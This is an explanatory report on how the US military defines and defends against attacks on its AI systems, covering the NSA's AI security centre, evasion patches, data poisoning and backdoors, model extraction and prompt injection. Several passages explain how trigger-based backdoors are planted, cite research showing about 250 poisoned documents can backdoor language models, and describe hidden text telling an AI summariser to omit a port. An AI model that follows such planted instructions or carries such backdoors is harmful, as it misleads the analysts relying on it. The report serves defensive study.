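# How the US military protects its AI systems from adversarial attack

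## What counter-AI means and which US defence bodies deal with it

In US law, counter-artificial intelligence, or counter-AI, means techniques for learning about an AI system, or how to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. The US Department of Defense uses AI for tasks ranging from identifying objects in drone footage to drafting documents, and an adversary may try to deceive, corrupt, steal or hijack any of these systems. Congress adopted the term in December 2024, when it ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's signals-intelligence agency, to set up a centre that writes guidance on defending against these techniques.

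### One model and the ways to reach it

The Defense Department has worked on models that find vehicles in drone images since 2017, when it started Project Maven to apply image-recognition software to drone video. Such a model takes an image and returns boxes, each with a label such as "truck" or "tank" and a score that roughly measures confidence. An analyst can then check the boxes and skip most of the footage of empty road.

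Engineers gather many thousands of images on which people have already drawn the correct boxes, rather than writing rules for what a truck looks like. A program repeatedly runs the model on these images, measures how far its boxes are from the human ones, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. This process is called training, and the numbers, often many millions of them, are the model's weights. The weights are stored in a file that engineers can copy to a server or to the drone itself. Running the trained model on a new image is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. Engineers cannot tell by reading the weights what the model will do with a given image, which is a large part of why tampering is hard to spot.

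An adversary can attack this system in at least four places. The training images may come from contractors or public collections, and someone who slips in wrongly labelled pictures can cause the finished model to overlook a particular vehicle. A thief can copy the model file, or a supplier's employee can alter it. The output travels over a link to a screen, and an intruder on that link can delete boxes or watch which vehicles the model misses. Unlike the other three, the input can be manipulated without breaking into anything, because the drone photographs the enemy's own vehicles, and their crews can paint them, cover them or park them as they like.

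Security engineers describe damage to an information system in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn what the system contains. The vehicle detector loses confidentiality when an enemy copies its weights, or works out from its answers which vehicles the training images showed. Integrity means that the data and the system's behaviour stay as their owners intended. A patterned tarpaulin that makes the detector label a tank as a truck breaks integrity, even though no one has touched a department computer. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A flood of junk images could overwhelm the server, or a field of cheap decoys might produce so many false detections that analysts switch the model off.

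Attacks on AI systems have standard names. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. Data poisoning corrupts training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a symbol on a vehicle's roof. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model or steals its files to copy it or learn how it behaves. A privacy attack recovers facts about the training data. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model processes, so that it follows them instead of its user's instructions. A jailbreak is wording that gets a language model past its own safety limits.

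### The definition in section 6504

Section 6504 of the U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024) legally defines counter-AI. The act, part of the annual series of laws authorising military spending, was approved on 23 December 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the wording in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*.

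The definition covers "techniques or procedures" with either of two immediate aims. The first is to "extract information about the behavior or characteristics" of an AI system. For example, an enemy might capture a drone and feed its detector thousands of pictures to see which ones it labels correctly. The second is "to learn how to manipulate" a system, as when the same enemy tries different tarpaulin patterns until the detector no longer recognises a tank. Either kind of technique counts as counter-AI only if its purpose is to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or of an "adjacent system".

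Both aims are kinds of learning, so read literally, the definition covers reconnaissance and mentions deception only as its purpose. Someone who poisons a public image collection without first studying a model would seem to fall outside it. This probably matters little, because the definition applies only within section 6504, which creates no offence or penalty, and serves there to set the subject of the NSA centre's guidance. A centre ordered to "prevent or mitigate" these techniques could hardly do so without discussing the attacks they lead to.

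The purpose clause matters more, because it separates counter-AI from accidental failure. Fog, or a new kind of truck missing from the training images, can fool the detector as badly as a tarpaulin can, but nobody intends it, so it is a reliability problem. The clause also has to separate enemies from red teams, the testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, because both use the same techniques and section 6504 has no word like "unauthorised" to distinguish them. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), does use that word in its definition of an AI security incident.

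Congress did not define "adjacent system" in the section, but the term most naturally means any system that an attacker can reach or harm through the AI. For example, some model file formats can carry ordinary program code, so a doctored vehicle detector could run hostile commands on the server that loads it while still detecting vehicles normally. The term also matters for AI agents, which choose and carry out actions through software tools. An attacker who takes over an agent with access to email has little need to damage the agent, because the mailbox is the more valuable target.

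The wording used in December 2024 had already appeared that year in S. 4230, a bill before the U.S. Congress. Unlike section 6504, that bill also listed classes of attack, four in the Senate text: data poisoning, evasion, privacy-based attacks and "abuse attacks". Warner's 2026 bill keeps the definition word for word but changes the term defined to "adversarial-artificial intelligence". Its list drops abuse attacks, adds model theft or extraction and attacks on a system's safety, alignment or access controls, and refers to the 2025 classification by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The additions fit a period in which language models had become a main target. The bill is not law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) shows that the amendment Congress enacted in December 2025 requires the NSA to write guidance on theft of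 AI technology by hostile states and leaves the definition unchanged.

An attack on AI is different from an attack carried out with AI. If a foreign service uses a language model to find flaws in a military logistics network, the target is the network, and the definition does not apply unless the network contains or adjoins an AI system. The tarpaulin, by contrast, is an attack on AI that a person could carry out with a paintbrush, although an attacker would probably use software to design the pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI from attack, and gives protection from cyberattack as an example. The same agency may still handle both subjects. Warner's bill would have the NSA share guidance on threats to advanced models and on foreign use of those models to break into critical infrastructure.

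### "Super intelligence" and the Department of War

Official names in this field have changed twice in just over a year. Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a second title, Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) calls the new title a secondary designation, and statutes still use the older name.

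On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A week earlier, he had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

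The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so the technologies in question are the same (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The term is easy to misread because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, while the government's definition includes a vehicle detector. The Marine Corps told personnel in a message of 23 October that the rules on security and acquisition also stay the same (cited in The Vanguard USA, 2026).

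Two offices have new names as a result. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, though section 6504 still uses the old name. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and matching amendments to existing laws. If Congress passed them, the scope of section 6504 could change too.

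### Who does what

Several bodies share the work of protecting the department's AI. The NSA, through its centre, writes guidance for the people who run national security systems (government systems for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work) and for the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. On the centre's public page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the agency describes its field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The vehicle detector learns the wrong thing from poisoned images, does the wrong thing when it meets the tarpaulin, and reveals the wrong thing when its weights leak. The agency regards the work as an extension of secure software development that also protects training data and models. It also asserts that adversaries are already using and testing tools against AI systems, but the page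 names no country or incident that would let an outsider check this.

The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the defence department. Congress put section 6504 in the intelligence part of the defence act, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American systems from people who do the same. The first job helps with the second, because an agency that watches foreign hackers should know what they are trying. But some of what the agency knows must stay classified, and an agency that breaks into foreign systems may have reason to keep quiet about a weakness it could exploit itself.

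The department's AI office oversees the use of data, analytics and AI across military operations. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, it supports the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, and its head has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. The chief information officer sets the cybersecurity rules for department networks, including the process for an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts a system's security risk before the system runs. The test offices, mainly that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, check whether systems work under realistic conditions, including attack. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds research on new defences. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is outside the department and does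 the same for the intelligence agencies.

These bodies do not all have the same priorities. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley to run the AI office in January 2026, he made speed the office's first duty and asked for monthly measurements of how fast AI reaches the forces. According to the War Department's account of his speech, he listed authority to operate, along with test and evaluation, among the barriers that the department would now treat as operational risks. He also announced a team that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

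Whether a safeguard is law or internal policy therefore matters a good deal in judging how well the department's AI is protected. Congress had written some safeguards into law a month before the speech. According to the Congressional Research Service summary, that act requires the department to adopt a security policy for all its AI, covering risks including data poisoning and jailbreaks, and bans eliminating certain cyber red teams without a certification to Congress. Hegseth's team cannot waive either provision, but the department writes the security policy and so decides much of what it will require.

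## How attacks on military AI systems work

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's civilian standards agency, classifies known attacks by whether the attacker acts during training or afterwards, and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The goals are close to those in ordinary computer security. NIST writes "privacy" where security engineers usually write "confidentiality", and for systems that generate text or images it adds the goal of getting round the owner's restrictions on use.

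Attackers differ in how much they know about the model they target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and knows how its engineers trained it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Most real enemies would fall between these two cases. For instance, they might know which public image collection a contractor used to train a detector, but not have the detector itself.

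### Evasion

A tank crew that uses a patterned tarpaulin to evade an object detector needs access only to its own tank. If the pattern works, the analyst gets a frame with no box marking the tank, just as they would if the road were empty.

An image reaches the detector as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three in a colour image). The error that training reduces is called the loss. An evader holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large, within a limit on how much the image may change:

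maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, δ the change to it, f the model, y the correct label, L the loss, and ε the largest change allowed in any one pixel. In research on digital images, ε is usually small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. A tank crew is instead limited by how much of the scene it can cover with a tarpaulin.

A simple model shows why small changes to a picture can change how a classifier labels it. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "tank" if the total score is above zero. Each picture has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and one picture of a tank gets a score of 0.8. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative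 weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 on average, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2. The classifier no longer labels the picture "tank", though a person would have trouble telling the two pictures apart.

Random noise of the same size as the attacker's changes has almost no effect on the score, because the pushes up and down mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, random shifts of 0.01 typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. A classifier can therefore do very well on noisy pictures and still fail against someone who picks the direction of every shift.

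A neural network behaves roughly linearly over small changes to its input. Someone who has the weights can calculate, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the loss. The best-known method takes one step in that direction, and stronger methods take many small steps. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the direction from the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and design the change on that. The change often works on the target model too, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories.

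In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, measured how much the extra knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on a public collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cars, ships and dogs. It labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then let an attacker alter every pixel and varied what the attacker knew.

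| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy helped only slightly, because even the least informed attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to just above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that the classifier was unusually easy to imitate because the pictures in this collection are very alike. A detector trained on classified imagery would probably be harder to copy, and they recommend that the department repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

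### Patterns in the physical world

An enemy crew has to put a pattern on the object the drone is filming, because it cannot alter the video itself. Researchers have managed this with small objects at close range. Printed spectacle frames misled face recognition, black and white stickers caused a classifier to misread road signs, and a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, because a detector considers many boxes of different sizes around the same object and the pattern has to fool it in every one.

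Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial patches, which are printed patterns meant to fool object detectors, with a Jeep Wrangler. They drove the Jeep around a remote property in high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. In some runs the Jeep carried the patches, and in others the patches lay on the ground along its route. The team then ran three detectors on the footage, two trained on satellite images of built-up areas and one trained on drone images of a Humvee in a desert. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

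When the researchers digitally pasted the patches into the detectors' training images, detection fell almost to zero for all three detectors. The printed patches had much less effect. In sample frames from 100 feet, detectors drew two boxes around parts of the Jeep where they had previously drawn one box around the whole vehicle. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

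The test has weaknesses. One of the three detectors often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch, and none had a category for Jeeps. The published account of the filmed runs gives a height at which the effect disappeared and some sample frames, but no detection rates for each height. Still, the gap between the digital and printed results is large enough to be convincing despite these weaknesses.

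Distance is the biggest obstacle. With the same lens, a patch seen from 25,000 feet would have to be 250 times as wide as one seen from 100 feet to cover the same number of pixels. A longer lens would reduce the width needed, but the drone's operator chooses the lens. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a useful patch would need to be at least the size of a football field, which is too big to use on anything that moves.

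The crew does not choose the camera's angle either, and a pattern painted on a roof looks like a sliver from the side. Designers can partly allow for this by optimising a pattern over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, and the RAND team did so for changes of scale. Weather is less well tested. The filming took place at one desert site, so it provides little evidence about rain, fog or snow, although anything that blurs the picture should also blur the pattern.

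Video makes the crew's task even harder. The RAND team calculated that if a patch hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to track it. This assumes that the detector's errors in different frames are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the detections would come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

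Switching from a camera to radar makes a printed patch useless, but radar can be fooled in other ways. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, inexpensive metal shapes that bounce radar signals straight back and appear as bright spots. One-foot reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a radar detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects, from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images that included reflectors brought the score back to 56 per cent. Even without retraining, a human analyst could use the bright spots to see where to look.

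In tests on audio, simple distortions did more damage than a mathematically optimised attack. The researchers tested a system that identifies speakers in Mandarin recordings and was right 82 per cent of the time. An optimised disturbance, designed to be inaudible, cut this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static cut it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent. The optimised disturbance failed when the researchers transmitted it by radio. However, they noted that a newer attack had worked over the air in quiet laboratories, with success rates of 70 to 100 per cent, and they considered audio the area closest to being a practical threat.

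### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attack takes place before the model is finished. The attacker must either add examples to the training data or gain access to the model while someone else is building it, but may need to know very little about its design.

An enemy could plant a backdoor in a tank detector by slipping pictures of tanks with a yellow triangle on the roof, all labelled "truck", into its training images. Training adjusts the weights to fit every example, and an easy way to fit these is to let the triangle count heavily towards "truck". The finished detector still recognises ordinary tanks, and it passes its tests because the test images contain no triangles. The operator sees nothing wrong until the enemy paints yellow triangles on its tanks. This attack requires some control over both the training data and the later input. Researchers first demonstrated a backdoor in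 an image classifier in 2017, using a small patch as the trigger, and others have since used sunglasses and earrings to trigger backdoors in face recognition.

Other poisoning attacks need no trigger. An attacker can target a few particular inputs, such as one type of vehicle, or try to reduce the model's accuracy overall. Overall attacks are the easiest to notice because the model gets worse on all kinds of inputs. An attacker who cannot control the labels can still make small changes to pictures that someone else will label correctly, though this usually takes more altered pictures.

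Attackers may find it fairly easy to get their examples into the training data. Some public collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and put new pictures at the old address. A supplier can also deliver a model that already contains a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived further training by the customer. Systems that keep learning after release are particularly exposed. If the department retrains its vehicle detector on footage from the front, the enemy supplies part of the training data whenever its vehicles are filmed.

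*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Researchers had long assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share, for example 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, who came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

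In one experiment, researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text of models of four sizes. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the trained model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on all four sizes of model with 250. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of that text. A share of 0.1 per cent would have required roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

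The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments on other behaviours. In one, they trained an existing chat model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages can subvert every language model. The largest model in their main experiment had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are bigger. They put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also leave open whether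 more complicated behaviour, such as plausibly leaving one army unit out of an intelligence summary, needs more documents than producing gibberish does.

### Extraction and inversion

In an extraction attack, an attacker who cannot steal the model file can send the model inputs and infer how it works from its answers. The attack does not change the model.

The linear classifier from the evasion example has 10,000 weights, plus perhaps one constant. Each query that returns an exact score gives the attacker one equation, so 10,001 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the whole model. Neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker cannot recover one exactly through queries, and that guaranteeing even an equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. But an attacker can often settle for a copy that gives similar answers most of the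 time. Researchers have also used queries to recover parts of commercial language models, including the size of their internal layers and, up to some mathematical ambiguity, one layer of weights. Someone who has captured the hardware can try other methods, such as measuring the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off as it runs.

Extraction is often preparation for another attack. In the RAND classifier test, having full knowledge rather than none improved the attack by 10 percentage points, which is useful but not decisive. The bigger advantage may be privacy, because an enemy with a good copy of the vehicle detector can test many tarpaulins indoors without US forces seeing the ones that fail.

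Attackers may also want the training data. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so an unusually low loss on a photograph suggests that it was in the training set. Used against a military model, this method, called membership inference, could reveal that American intelligence had pictures of a particular vehicle. Property inference recovers facts about the data as a whole, such as what fraction of it shows snow.

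Attackers use model inversion to try to reconstruct training data, but people tend to exaggerate what it can do. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it produces images that resemble a class of training examples and cannot directly reconstruct the examples themselves. Yet a former head of digital transformation at the CIA claims in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, that researchers used it in 2020 to extract the actual faces on which a commercial system had trained. Other methods do recover real examples, but the attacker needs more to start with, such as all the rest of the training data or the model's weights. Language models leak training data more readily, because they memorise some passages word for word, and a user who types the beginning of such a passage may get the rest.

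During an extraction attack, the system's operator sees ordinary queries, though there may be suspiciously many of them. If the enemy is querying a captured drone, the operator does not see the queries at all.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the software has fetched as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the decades-old flaw that lets a website visitor type a database command into a form and have the database run it. In a direct attack, the user types the hostile text. In an indirect attack, someone else plants it in a web page, an email or a file, and the user is usually the victim.

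Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise forty foreign news reports about shipping. One report contains an instruction, hidden from human readers, for any AI summariser to leave out a certain port. The attacker doesn't need to break into a system or change the model's weights, because the model processes the hidden instruction together with the analyst's request. If the model follows the instruction, the analyst receives a fluent summary with the port missing, and can discover the omission only by reading the forty reports that the summary was meant to replace.

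The attacker needs to know, or guess, that a model will process the document. Knowing the model's weights helps but is often unnecessary, because the attack can be written in plain language. Researchers have shown that planted text can make a system give false summaries, hide sources, pass on private data or spend time on pointless tasks. Adding a single document to the store where a system looks up its answers can be enough. A model that controls an AI agent can also carry out the planted instruction, for example by forwarding emails.

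Developers train models to prioritize the developers' instructions over outside text, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that models were still highly vulnerable to direct attacks and advised developers to design systems assuming that the model will sometimes produce hostile output.

### What attackers have actually done

The real cases of evasion and poisoning that NIST has documented are all civilian. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people wearing masks or holding up pictures and videos of someone else. Federal prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. Spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt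 Gmail's spam filter, which was being trained on them. In 2016, Twitter users ruined Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day.

Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 attempts at evasion. The attackers had mostly used simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and none appeared to have used the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. These cases are a poor guide to what a foreign intelligence service could do, but they suggest that people try simple methods first.

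The public evidence on military systems is much weaker. The former CIA official writes in The Cipher Brief that attackers have exploited some of these vulnerabilities, but names no incident. The essay's example of a drone that mistakes enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure is hypothetical, and its warning about hostile states doesn't identify China, Russia or anyone else. The NSA's public assertion that adversaries already use such tools is just as unspecific. Attacks may still have happened. When an evasion succeeds, the system detects nothing, so its operators may not notice the attack, and a government that discovered one would have good reasons to keep it secret. But an outsider cannot estimate from these sources how often fielded military AI is attacked, or by whom.

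### The dispute over feasibility

An August 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas that attacks on AI would affect most immediately. The essay in The Cipher Brief calls counter-AI possibly the most consequential AI competition. It mainly argues that defenders have to protect against every attack while an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and that the people who build AI systems often work apart from the people who secure them. It adds that an adversary who corrupts an intelligence system can mislead a government without stealing anything.

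Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies, partly because the patches on the Jeep failed. They also argued that an enemy who wants to alter the pixels directly must first break into the department's network, and could then do more harm than fooling a classifier would. An enemy outside the network can use camouflage nets, decoys and radio noise, which cost less and often work on human analysts too. Once the department discovers a pattern, it can retrain the model to recognise it, so an expensive attack may work only once.

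*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker with network access, conventional cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, strong cybersecurity is the first line of defence against many and probably most attacks on AI.

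Two of RAND's reasons are weaker than they look. An intruder could do worse things than tamper with a classifier, but a conspicuous attack ends the intrusion, and a spy might well prefer to keep one type of vehicle hidden for a year. Retraining starts only after someone notices the problem. In the scenario that the RAND team studied, people check the detector's positive results, and a hidden vehicle doesn't produce one. The team acknowledges this problem and recommends combining several sensors, but warns that sensors can fail together, as in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her earlier track each time.

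The RAND study is also narrower than its reputation as a general rebuttal suggests. It covers hiding things from cameras, radar and speech systems. It does not cover decoys that flood analysts with false alarms, attacks delivered through a network, poisoned training data or language models. Someone can accept all of RAND's findings about adversarial patches and still think counter-AI is urgent because of other attacks.

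Language models provide the best argument of this kind because they weaken several of RAND's premises. A model that summarises foreign websites or incoming email takes in the enemy's text as part of its job, so the enemy does not need the break-in that RAND assumed digital delivery requires. Distance, angle and weather, which ruined the printed patches, do not affect text, which normally arrives exactly as written. An enemy also needs less inside knowledge if the department builds on a commercial model that anyone can query, because the enemy can rehearse on the same model or a closely related one. Retraining against one discovered example also protects a model less when the attacker can reword a sentence with almost no effort.

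RAND's argument about cheaper alternatives holds up better. An enemy who wants to mislead an intelligence summary can plant a false news story, which may deceive the analyst as well as the model and does not look like an attack if someone finds it. An attacker also still needs access, because a planted instruction achieves nothing until the right system processes it. A model on a classified network that handles only the department's own documents is hard to reach from outside. The most exposed military language models are therefore probably those that process large amounts of material from strangers, such as models used for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information.

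## How the NSA's AI security centre is organised, and its British counterpart

The NSA had a centre working on attacks of this kind more than a year before Congress required one. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's outgoing director, announced it at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. According to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center*, he placed it within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with private companies and foreign partners to protect the defence industrial base, chiefly against China and Russia. Nakasone said the United States was ahead in AI but could not take its lead for granted.

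The location makes sense because private companies build much of the AI that the department uses. A contractor may train a vehicle detector entirely on its own computers, which the NSA does not run and cannot normally inspect. The Collaboration Center already gave defence contractors free security services, so the new centre could start with companies used to dealing with the NSA. The AI centre published its first guidance in April 2024, and the law that followed in December gave it a legal footing.

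### What the NSA has made public

The centre's official aim is to promote the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base. According to the NSA's public page, the centre finds and counters weaknesses in AI systems, builds partnerships with industry and outside experts, and develops, evaluates and promotes good security practice. It wants to work with companies, universities, national laboratories, the other intelligence agencies and the rest of the government. The NSA's main selling point to these partners is its knowledge of foreign hackers, which it promises to use in "Intel-Driven collaboration".

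The page gives much less detail about the centre itself, omitting the name of its head, the number of staff and the budget. In November 2026, more than three years after Nakasone's announcement, it still stated that the centre "will be located" in the Collaboration Center, so the NSA has probably changed little in the text except "AI" to "SI".

Other public sources don't show how large the centre is. The NSA as a whole probably employs more than 30,000 people, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report. The government also discloses its annual request for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget. The request for fiscal year 2027 was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization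 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the committee keeps nearly all the details in a classified annex. An outsider cannot tell whether the centre has twenty people or several hundred, which matters because a small office can write good guidance but cannot test many models.

### Section 6504

In Section 6504, *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, the U.S. Congress ordered the NSA director to establish the centre within 90 days. The act became law on 23 December 2024, so the deadline was 23 March 2025. The director could presumably meet it with the centre Nakasone had started.

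The law gives the centre two functions. It must develop guidance to prevent or mitigate counter-AI techniques, and promote secure ways of adopting AI among managers of national security systems and the defence industrial base. Congress did not limit who the counter-AI guidance is for, so the centre can also write it for civilian organisations such as hospitals, although military readers presumably come first.

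The director may also give the centre "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate". This lets the director expand the centre's work without going back to Congress, for instance by having its staff examine a vehicle detector that the Army plans to buy. The NSA has already publicly promised to find and counter weaknesses, which goes further than writing guidance and promoting good practice, and probably relies on this clause. But the clause only lets the director add tasks, and nothing in section 6504 would let the centre force the Army to hand over the detector.

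Congress barred the director from closing the centre for three years, until 23 December 2027. The director must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report at least six months before any closure. The report would be due by 23 June 2027 if the centre were to close on the first permitted day.

The report must explain the reasons for closure, including the centre's effectiveness, its priority and the "resource trades", meaning what else the NSA could do with the people and money. The committees do not have to agree, but six months gives them time to hold hearings or try to change the law. The director would also have to say whether the centre had worked, though the public might never see that assessment.

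This protection is fairly weak. Section 6504 sets no minimum for staff or spending, so a director who lost interest could leave the centre with three people and still comply. Congress sometimes sets such minimums for intelligence agencies. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the CIA's Chaplain Corps to have at least six chaplains.

### Guidance against theft and sabotage

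Section 6601 of the same 2026 act amended section 6504 to give the NSA centre the added function of developing guidance to defend AI technologies "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The amendment moved the open-ended function from paragraph (3) to paragraph (4) and the disestablishment clause from subsection (d) to subsection (e), so older descriptions of the law cite the old numbering. The three-year period still runs from December 2024.

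In preparing the guidance, the NSA director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, focusing on cybersecurity risks and on problems specific to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The director must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would be most useful to such a state. These include anything that would speed up its own AI programme, such as model weights, and anything that would let it tamper with American systems, such as a supplier of training data. Finally, the director must identify strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks.

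Section 6601 is short, but it widens the centre's work. The definition of counter-AI focuses on attackers who want to undermine a system's security, while section 6601 also covers a state that steals a model to build better AI of its own and never touches an American military system. The most attractive targets for such theft are probably the large commercial developers, and the department may never use some of their models. Congress therefore allows the director to share the guidance with research organisations and private companies in general, and to work with them on a voluntary basis while preparing it.

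The NSA does not appear to have released a document in answer to section 6601 by mid-November 2026, eleven months after the act became law. Its earlier guidance on deploying AI, which includes advice on protecting model weights, predates the act. The law sets no deadline. It requires the director to "publish" the guidance, which would normally mean releasing it to everyone, but the same sentence allows the director to choose the recipients and to share it at a classified level. A few companies may already have a classified version.

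### The research test-bed

Outside researchers usually have to study a leading commercial model much as a black-box attacker would, because its developer keeps the weights secret. For two years, some senators have wanted the NSA centre to run a test-bed, a secure computing environment where researchers could study such a model more closely with the developer's consent. A university team might, for example, search the weights for a backdoor instead of only trying to guess the input that triggers it.

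The June 2024 version of the law, the U.S. Congress' *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* (2024), listed a test-bed as the centre's first function. Company and academic researchers would have had access at a subsidised price, and other federal agencies at cost. The NSA could have restricted what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified information or a developer's proprietary information. The bill also required the director to find ways to give qualified independent researchers access to models, possibly through contract incentives, and the centre to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at NIST.

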